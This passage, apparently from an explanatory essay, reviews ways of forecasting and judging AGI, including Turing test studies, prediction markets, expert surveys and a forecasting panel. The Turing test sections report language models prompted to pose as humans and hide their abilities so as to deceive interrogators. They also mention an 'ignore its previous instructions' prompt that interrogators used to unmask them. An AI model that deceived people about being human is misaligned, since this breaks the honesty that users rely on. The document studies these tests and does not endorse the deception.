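They recruited 126 undergraduates and, as a replication, 158 people through Prolific, a site that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which was the human. Messages could not exceed 300 characters. The 1,023 rounds that counted had a median of eight messages, so most interrogators could ask only a few questions.

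The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could catch an obvious machine.

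Later they ran a 15-minute version with 205 new Prolific participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI for the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
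| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at finding the human. Passing is easier in a small study, because a real difference may not show up with few games. Undergraduates chose LLaMa over the real person in 45% of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5's pass doesn't depend on a small sample, since interrogators in both groups chose it over the real person well over half the time.

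The 15-minute version answers part of the complaint that five minutes is too short, since both language models still passed. But LLaMa, with the same persona and the same kind of participants, scored nine percentage points lower than in the five-minute version, and ELIZA scored about eleven points lower. The samples are too small for either drop to be conclusive, but the drops give some reason to doubt that a 15-minute result would hold for two hours.

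GPT-4.5 and LLaMa easily met Turing's own numerical standard. Even with the basic prompt, interrogators identified them correctly less than 70% of the time overall. But the standard is low enough that ELIZA, a 1960s program, nearly met it with Prolific participants, who identified it correctly only 73% of the time.

It satisfies none of the four versions of the Turing test that forecasters use. The Loebner format is the closest, since it also sets one bot against one person on a split screen and requires the bot to fool half the judges. GPT-5 fooled half, but for 15 minutes instead of 25 and against members of the public. The interviews were far too short for Barnett's question and the wager, and Barnett's question also requires expert judges. Manifold's time requirement is slightly more debatable. One trader called the five-minute result strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or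 soon would. Another, who had tried the experiment online, replied that the participants were "not exactly smart" and that it was certainly not a high-quality test.

### Gullibility and humanlikeness

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, makes two objections. One is that the experimenters made the test too easy, since fooling many people briefly doesn't mean a machine could fool "a trained judge for hours". He credits Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, with quickly noticing that the paper was less convincing in its details. This objection is about which test the models passed, and Barnett's rules already meet it.

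Marcus's other objection, that a Turing test measures human gullibility, would apply to Barnett's test as well. In 2014 the makers of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, announced that it had passed the Turing test and called the result historic. The program dodged questions and changed the subject, and it contributed nothing lasting to AI. Marcus sees the slangy, introverted persona used in 2025 as the same kind of trick, and points out that without the persona, GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA.

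Jones and Bergen reply that a trick can't explain the whole result, because each verdict compares the model with a real person, so a model wins more than half the time only if it seems more human than most of the people it is compared with. They also see nothing improper in using a prompt, since somebody wrote ELIZA's instructions too. Their reply seems right, within limits, since interrogators would not prefer GPT-4.5 to fellow students merely because it wrote in lower case.

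But their own data support Marcus on what the test measures. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, concludes that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

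A Turing test can give the wrong result for an AGI question in either direction. A system could pass without being able to do a week's work, or it could do the work but might fail because its answers were too good. To pass, AI has to conceal more of its ability as it improves. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the last traditional Loebner contest in 2018, pointed out that a bot that gives the exact population of Norway is more useful than a person who has no idea, but less convincing as a human.

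Human participants can fail too. In the forum discussion of *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one person who tried the experiment online found it surprisingly hard to convince others that they were human. Another exposed the AI within two questions by asking how many words were in the question. Judges can't rely on a weakness like this for long, because developers tend to fix it in the next model.

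Later experiments have varied the test's setting more than its difficulty. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, and human judges were correct about 73% of the time, so they identified machines more often in speech than in text. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group chats where all participants judged one another, and people still sometimes mistook models for humans. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model passed in Finnish, which the researchers attribute partly to judges underestimating how well an AI could reproduce Finnish culture. No published test appears to combine two-hour interviews with a panel of AI experts.

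### A test that nobody holds

The Loebner contest dropped its judges in 2019 and let the public, including schoolchildren, chat with bots they knew to be bots. It then ended. The Metaculus question on its silver medal opened in September 2021, after the contest had ended, and drew only five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. The question closed as Ambiguous in the same month that Jones and Bergen released their result. Machines had become far better at imitating people, but the question ended without an outcome because no one was awarding the medal.

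Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew far more interest, with 791 forecasters and a final estimate of 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to forecasts but not yet resolved. Another Metaculus question, on how many years after the silver test AGI will arrive, had a median of 1.33 years in October 2025, but it depends on being able to date the silver test.

The wager is better protected against the test never being held. Its rules provide for a final session in 2029, which Long Now will organise. Any committee member who wants an earlier session has to raise the money for it, and Long Now may refuse to run more than two. Barnett's question has no organiser. Somebody would have to recruit AI experts as both judges and human participants, take up hours of their time, and publish the result. A company with a strong model has little reason to pay for proof that its model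 can deceive people.

The forecasts seem to reflect this difference. In autumn 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, which covers the wager, stood at 85%. Barnett's question had a median of May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds before 2030. Based on pass marks alone, the wager should have had the lower forecast, and a guaranteed test date is the most likely reason it didn't. Even so, 85% looks high for a test that a perfect imitator would pass 56% of the time in one trial, unless forecasters expect several attempts or a machine that judges find more human than real people.

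Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was at 60% in July 2025. It resolves based on who Long Now announces as the winner, so either man could also settle it by conceding. Kurzweil did not accept that the chatbot Goostman had passed the test, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected many dubious claims before a real one.

Traders on Manifold raised another obstacle, which is that developers train commercial models to be honest about being AI. One trader argued that nobody would ever train a model to lie as well as the test requires, in which case Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet, however capable AI becomes. That prediction is too strong, because a few paragraphs of instructions were enough to make GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 pose as people, and anyone with the computing power can retrain a downloadable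 model such as LLaMa. But it would be much harder for a model to keep passing as human through two hours of hostile questions from people who know how to get round its instructions. Interrogators in the San Diego experiment did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

The clock shows a mean, not a median, and the market treats 2049 as "2049 or later", so a small chance of a very late date shifts it a lot. When the clock showed 2031, a trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which put the median no later than 2029.

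### The drop-in remote worker

Manifold's traders faced the same issues when interpreting another set of markets. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* belongs to a series with one market for each year up to 2048. The description defines AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, with the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". The creator later deleted their account, leaving no one to explain how quickly a system must learn to qualify.

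A moderator proposed that the series copy the clock and its Turing test. Many traders objected that they had bet NO because the description suggested that no Turing test would be enough. One argued that leading companies try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a test of deception would resolve a year or two late. Another thought that examiners would fill any rigorous test with trick questions that many humans would fail and the next models would answer.

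The main alternative was the "drop-in remote worker", a phrase from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* for an AI that a company could hire much as it hires a remote employee. This criterion is closer to what most people want to know, and it doesn't require the AI to pass as human. Critics replied that an agent might replace a programmer on one code repository without learning from experience, and so meet the new definition while failing the original one. Others answered that an AI able to do most remote jobs would almost certainly have to learn as it worked.

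The moderator disclosed that they had bet heavily on NO and had their own AGI market with a competing definition. They expected the remote-worker standard to be harder to meet, which would have favoured their bet, so they leaned towards the Turing test partly to avoid appearing biased. They also claimed that everybody at least agreed that passing a long, informed, adversarial test was necessary for AGI, but a trader disagreed. Cancelling the markets was also unpopular because it would take back profits that people had already made.

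Towards the end, the discussion moved to the share of economically valuable remote work that AI can do. One trader accepted this as a better proxy but warned that it could end up measuring how fast companies adopt AI. Another suggested counting the jobs AI could do, whether or not it was actually doing them, but admitted that this would be harder to judge.

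## Researcher surveys: "all tasks" against "all occupations"

Manifold's traders ended up discussing how much of people's work AI could do. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers a version of that question since 2016. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks when machines will outperform people at everything, without using the term AGI. The question has two wordings, and each respondent sees one of them, chosen at random. Nobody resolves or scores the answers, but the random split makes it possible to test the effect of the wording, and the two versions produce dates about seventy years apart.

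### The two definitions

One version of the question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labor", which is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both versions include instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

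*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest round with published results. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They kept the invitation vague about the topic and offered most recipients $50. Of those they reached, 2,778 (15%) replied. The question about tasks was answered by 1,714 respondents and the one about occupations by 774.

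Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The dates below, from the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
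| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is much smaller for low probabilities. In 2023 the average curve reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

These forecasts are too old for 2047 to be quoted as what AI researchers think today. The date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Some of the narrower forecasts were already too late when respondents made them. In 2022, as 80,000 Hours points out, they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran a fourth round in 2024 and wrote in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (October 2025) that results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by May 2026. The gap between the wordings has been more stable than the dates and appeared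 in all of the first three rounds.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the survey's second experiment, half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until each was reached. The other half saw three periods and estimated the probability that machines would reach the milestone within each. The periods were 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations but 10, 20 and 40 for tasks, because of a mistake in 2016 that AI Impacts kept for consistency.

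In 2023, people who supplied the years put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, while people who supplied the probabilities put it 34 years away. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way. Grace and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in earlier rounds. They don't know which method is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which makes the published date of 2047 a blend of roughly 2040 and 2057.

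Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw 2023 answers. These are the medians before any curve fitting:

| What respondents had to supply | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
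| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The gap between tasks and occupations appears in the answers people typed, whichever way AI Impacts asked the question, so the statistical analysis did not create it.

### Why the gap is a puzzle

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, including the task of fitting the others together, they can do every occupation. The reverse doesn't follow, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, and its probability by any given date should be at least as high. But wherever the raw medians can be compared, they put full automation of labour later or make it less likely.

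The wording of the occupations question makes this odder. It refers to an occupation as "the task" and requires only that suitable machines "could be built". If anything, that is an easier condition to meet than requiring machines that can already do the work.

Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's answers cannot both be right. The clearest example is AI research. 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2043. For the same year, the median chance of machines doing *every* task, including AI research, was 30%.

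Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They and others have suggested several explanations, and the survey's data allow a rough test of each.

Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes. The median chance was 50% within 40 years for all tasks and 10% within 50 years for all occupations. To explain the whole gap, the probability of disruption would have to be at least 80%, even if disruption ruled out automation completely, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. In other parts of the survey, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. Respondents may have feared other disasters too, but it is hard to believe they thought disruption was that likely.

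Perhaps respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and forecast when machines would actually replace workers. That mistake is easy to make, because "full automation of labor" does sound like a description of an economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the same mistake. It says the occupations estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the definition expressly rules out that requirement. Some of the answers also fit this explanation. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters for occupations, one near zero and one near certainty, but not for tasks. Two readings of the question would produce that pattern, but so would two camps with opposite views of AI. The AI researcher result fits less well.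 AI companies would surely be quick to adopt a machine that did their own research better and more cheaply, so slow adoption can't explain much of a delay there.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named and dated a job they expected to be among the last automated. So they had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, and the slowest item sets the date, as with the Metaculus checklists. People asked about "every task" did not answer these questions first and may have pictured ordinary tasks.

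The jobs respondents named help to rule out another idea, that "occupations" made people think of physical work while "tasks" didn't. Grace and colleagues report that the largest group of answers, 91 of them, fell under computing and mathematics, followed by 77 in the sciences and 56 for healthcare practitioners. If respondents had seen manual work as the main obstacle, they should have named plumbers and electricians more often. The answers also give little support to the suggestion from 80,000 Hours that people were thinking of jobs society would reserve for humans, such as the priesthood.

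80,000 Hours also wonders whether respondents weren't thinking carefully. Some weren't, since 196 of them gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. But random carelessness would obscure the difference between the two wordings, and is unlikely to push it in the same direction in three surveys. AI Impacts had also tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and Grace reports that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. A high response rate doesn't prove that people read the instructions carefully, though, and skimming past "Think feasibility, not adoption" would produce a consistent error.

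The best remaining explanations for the gap are that respondents to the "all occupations" question had a hard-to-automate job in mind, and that they took it to be about when automation is adopted rather than when it becomes feasible. Both probably contribute. AI Impacts could separate them by asking some people about all occupations without first bringing up specific jobs, and asking others for two dates, one for when automation becomes feasible and one for when it happens.

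### Which date gets quoted

Readers rarely see both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of them. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Readers of those six articles would not learn that a slightly different question had moved the answer into the next century.

Adamczewski's remedy is to pool the answers, weighting each wording equally, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is reasonable if the two questions are about the same event, only worded differently. If half the respondents were forecasting feasibility and the other half adoption, 2073 is not a forecast of either. The dates also depend on the choice to weight the wordings equally. Pooling does at least stop writers from picking whichever date suits them, and Adamczewski's advice to quote a range instead of a single year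 is sound in either case.

### How much disagreement comes from definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions of AGI explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about when it will arrive.

They argue for "some" by separating three stages that forecasters often treat as one: an AI system with the relevant abilities exists, companies deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. These stages may be far apart in time. In US manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

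The report also cites the AI Impacts gap, but describes it wrongly. In its chapter on methods, it contrasts full automation with machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It would make the 69 years look like the natural distance between "most" and "all", whereas both of AI Impacts' wordings required everything. The gap shows that one population's answers are unstable. It doesn't show that rival experts hold different definitions. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, according to its authors, who checked and revised it.)

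The best evidence that wording does not explain all of the disagreement among experts comes from a question with little room for interpretation. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. Sarma and colleagues trace such disagreements to three issues: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how sharply progress will accelerate once AI does AI research. How fast AI spreads affects only the later stages, so two people can disagree about it and still agree on when the first capable system will exist.

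In the AI Impacts data, changing the wording from tasks to occupations moved the median by 50 years, from 20 to 70, among respondents who gave a number of years. Among those who saw the tasks wording, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, a spread of 43 years. So the wording moved the typical answer about as far as researchers differed from one another when given the same definition. Some of that spread may come from people reading the definition differently, but probably not all of it.

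People who share a definition can also keep disagreeing after seeing a good deal of evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well, so a year of results was too little to show which group's long-run forecast was better.

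### What a survey question has to settle

Telling people to think about feasibility is evidently not enough. The same AI Impacts survey has a better formula for 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. It defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would. Applying this test to "all occupations" would make the question much harder to read as one about employment.

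The cost condition needs a numerical limit. "More cheaply" excludes a machine that does superb work at twice a person's wage, and it isn't clear whether the price includes the cost of developing the machine. The AI Forecasting Dictionary would allow a machine 10,000 times as expensive as an employee. The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* allows five times the cost of human labour and leaves out physical work altogether. Whether to include physical work matters a great deal, because respondents in 2023 thought AI was 17 years from an even chance of being able to wire a new house, and anyone who took "every task" literally would have to put that milestone at least as far away.

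"Every" also means that a single exception can determine the date, and "better than human workers" doesn't specify which workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, avoided both problems. It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and took its list of tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations.

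Finally, respondents need to know which futures to leave out. A date that assumes no disruption is a conditional forecast. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance on that assumption, but also sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent it, should give it only a 40% chance overall. The dates for all tasks therefore can't be compared directly with the Metaculus medians, which don't make that assumption. The clause is also unclear about regulation, because a government that halted AI development would deliberately disrupt some science, and many people would not call that negative. This has become a practical problem for surveys of AI researchers. In a new one, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Such respondents would need to know whether to assume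 that this happens.

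## Expert panels and company announcements as judges of AGI

Nobody scores the answers to AI Impacts' surveys because nobody is responsible for deciding when machines can do every task. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the forecasters can decide some of the outcomes themselves. LEAP began in June 2025 and puts new questions to the same people about once a month. Many can be settled with ordinary evidence, such as a benchmark score, but a few, including the one on AGI, depend on what the panelists say in future.

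*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP had 339 experts after its first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also took part. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one. On questions that resolve soon, LEAP also ties rewards to accuracy, using a scoring rule under which people do best by reporting what they believe. AI Impacts' payments didn't depend on accuracy.

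When a survey draws a fresh sample each time, the average may change only because different people replied. Sarma and colleagues note that a fixed panel makes it possible to see whether individuals have changed their minds. For example, LEAP panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10, in both 2025 and 2026. Among experts who answered both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Although this rise was small, 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

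### The AGI question

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year they would expect this to happen, if it does.

For this question, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times what a person would cost for equivalent work.

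This definition fixes several faults in the AI Impacts wordings. It specifies which workers the machine has to beat, and it holds their skill at the 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as professionals start to use better AI. The cost limit applies to running the system, so nobody has to work out how to divide the cost of developing it among its users. But the definition still includes the word "every", so a system that beat the best lawyers, programmers and accountants would fail if it were only as good as an average literary translator.

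A footnote in the post where the Forecasting Research Institute published the results describes a different event:

| | Question as the post's main text gives it | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI must beat | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | "top human performance" |
| On how much work | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks" |
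| Cost limit | Five times equivalent human labour | None |
| Who decides | More than half of LEAP's panelists | Nobody; the event itself counts |

Each version is harder in one respect. Beating the best person alive is much more demanding than beating the 90th percentile, but a system could manage the vast majority of all work tasks and still perform very badly in a few occupations. The footnote is probably a loose summary of the main text, which gives the full criteria, so the results below are best read as answers to the main text's version. Anyone quoting the footnote, however, would attach the same dates to a different milestone.

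The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the date by which experts see an even chance of AGI, because it leaves out the 20% of futures in which the panel has not agreed by 2100. Let F(t) be the probability that agreement comes by year t, supposing that it comes at all. The overall probability is then

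P(agreement by year t) = 0.8 × F(t),

which reaches 0.5 when F(t) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. That value is halfway between 0.5, which F reaches in 2050, and 0.75, which it reaches in 2065. A straight line between the two gives an overall median of about 2057. By the same method, the lower quartile moves from 2039 to about 2042, and the upper quartile moves well past 2065. All of these dates are rough, partly because the median probability and the median years may come from different people.

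The Metaculus crowd's median for general AI in July 2026 was November 2030, nearly 27 years earlier. Some of that gap must come from the criteria, since Metaculus requires four demonstrations, while LEAP requires superiority in every desk job and then a majority vote. But the experts' record suggests that they also underestimate the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers LEAP's survey of late 2025, reports that AI had outpaced most panelists' short-term forecasts on benchmarks. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR, a group that tests AI systems, had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

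### Forecasting what a panel will say

Intersubjective resolution settles a question by other people's judgement instead of by an observation. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues for a version called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgements. This is useful for questions about human extinction because forecasters can be scored immediately, whereas no one could score them after the event.

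Using a panel's opinion to resolve a question risks encouraging conformity, because a forecaster who has evidence that the others lack will score best by predicting what they will say without it. LEAP's AGI question reduces this risk by using the panel's opinion at the time of resolution, when everyone will have seen much more of what AI can do. A forecaster who is right about AI can expect the panel to agree by then.

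A panel may be slow to accept that AGI has arrived, and the forecast has to allow for that delay. Suppose 30% of panelists will never accept that any machine is AGI. A majority of the whole panel then requires about 71% of the others to agree (0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71), which could take years longer than convincing half of them. Panelists are also unlikely to check a system against every non-physical occupation before they vote. Many will probably go by their general impression of AI, so the exact numbers in the definition would matter less than they seem to.

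The result of a close vote would also depend on who is on the panel. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. The team reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and says the forecasts barely changed, but the same correction could change the result of a majority vote. Suppose 80% of the panelists with ties to Effective Altruism think AGI exists, and 40% of the rest do. Without reweighting, 51% of the panel agrees and the question resolves YES. If the answers are reweighted so that the group counts for 14% of the panel, 46% agrees and the question resolves NO.

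This panel is also unlikely to still exist when the question matters. LEAP plans to run its surveys through 2028. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, and by only 4% between the second and the third. The experts' average age was 37 in 2025, so a typical member would be 69 in 2057. A forecast for that year is about what a majority of people whom nobody has recruited yet would say. This makes the question similar to Manifold's AGI clock, where the resolver has to imagine how a panel would vote.

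### The 2030 scenario question

In another LEAP question, the institute confused what the panel would decide with what would actually happen. The first survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely has a workable new idea in science. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario falls between these two. Panelists had to estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

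On average, the experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues' paper, released on 10 November 2025, reported the figure for rapid as a 23% *chance* that the world would most resemble that scenario. But the experts had estimated a share of votes, not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

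The two numbers are related. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share they expect to choose it otherwise. The average share they should expect is

share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

This equals p if the panel would be unanimous and correct either way, so that a = 1 and b = 0. Otherwise it can be far from p. If an expert answers 23% and expects a = 0.85 and b = 0.10, then p is about 17%. With a = 0.90 and b = 0.20, the same answer implies that p is only about 4%. An expert who thinks rapid progress is impossible would still answer 25% if they expected a quarter of their colleagues to mistake the latest model for rapid progress.

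The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored this question by squared error, under which panelists do best by giving the average share they expect. Under absolute error, they would do best by giving the median. Someone who gave rapid progress a 23% chance and expected the panel to be unanimous either way would then do best by answering zero, because it was more likely than not that nobody would choose "rapid". Few people work this out during a survey, especially after reading three and a half pages of scenarios.

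A member of the public spotted the error within about two weeks of the paper's release. The institute quickly accepted the first objection, that the figure was about which of three scenarios would be the best match, not whether "rapid" would come true in full. The objection about vote shares took longer to resolve, and a second reader worked through the arithmetic and discussed it with the team. By early December, the paper had a new sentence saying that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI is closest to the rapid scenario.

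The new sentence matches the question, but it doesn't change the answers panelists had already given. One superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if the question were about the chance of rapid progress. Since even the team that wrote the question described it wrongly, other panelists probably misread it too. The 23% is therefore likely a mix of vote shares and probabilities that nobody can now separate.

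The team asked about votes because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a question about votes can be scored anyway. The team also replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's five main findings, so the criticism did not greatly affect the results. Both points are fair, but the paper's readers wanted to know what experts believe about AI. The second reader suggested asking for that belief directly, leaving it unscored, and adding a separate, scored question about the vote. This would take panelists only a little longer and would solve most of the problem.

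The vote in 2030 may not be straightforward either. The reader who first spotted the error thought the slow scenario was so ambitious that it had less than a one in a thousand chance of coming true by 2030. The team said some panelists thought the scenario had already happened. Agents that can work unattended for a day have since made the software part of it look modest. People who disagree this much about the present could look at the same world in 2030 and choose different scenarios.

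LEAP's AGI question is better designed in this respect because panelists give a probability. But it is the probability that the panel will agree, and the institute's heading for the results is that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100. The heading presents a forecast about a vote as a forecast about the world, much as the 2025 paper did.

### Councils, language models and analysts

A standing group of judges can resolve questions that have no good source of evidence. In 2019 Parallel Forecast, the project behind the AI Forecasting Dictionary, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI. Any forecasting project could send it a question.

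The council was meant mainly to judge abilities that nobody bothers to demonstrate. Suppose that in 2000 someone had predicted that by 2020 a program would become superhuman at Othello by playing only against itself. The methods existed by 2020, but if no one had used them for Othello, the prediction would have failed on a technicality. The council could instead judge whether it was more than 95% certain that somebody with 2020 technology and a stated budget could have built the program. It could also decide whether success on a new benchmark was equivalent to success on an abandoned one, or whether a program contained too much hand-written knowledge to count as self-taught.

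A council with these powers could help with the weak AGI question on Metaculus, where nobody has a reason to test a current model on an old Atari game. Forecasters would have to guess how the council will estimate the test's result instead of whether anyone will run the test. This is an improvement only if the council will know more at the deadline than forecasters know when they answer. It probably will know more about the computing power used in the largest training run, but it may know no more than anyone else about the risk that a much larger model causes human extinction.

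A forecasting question can name one person as its judge instead of a panel. A 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts included forecasts of the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Using one judge avoids split votes, but Bostrom would be 127 in 2100 and probably not alive to judge the last of these dates.

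Language models can also resolve questions. Bosse and colleagues used agents to write 1,499 questions, then gave each one to three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro to resolve. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which the three disagreed. On the 100 questions that an expert forecaster also resolved by hand, the system made four mistakes. Because the sample is small, Bosse and colleagues adjust the error rate slightly upwards, to (4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%, and put the plausible range at 1.6% to 9.8%.

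That is accurate enough for most purposes, but two of the four mistakes came from the only three questions in the sample that should have been annulled, meaning closed without an outcome. The system annulled five questions across the full set, whereas the rate in the hand-checked sample implies it should have annulled about 45. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept a search result without checking whether the question allowed that source.

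An automated resolver that nearly always finds an answer would be a poor judge of AGI, because the hardest decision is often whether the criteria apply at all. The 95% accuracy also comes from questions that passed a strict filter. The agents drafted 14,073 questions and kept about one in nine. A question survived only if another agent judged it very certain that software could resolve it, so "Does AGI exist?" would surely have been rejected.

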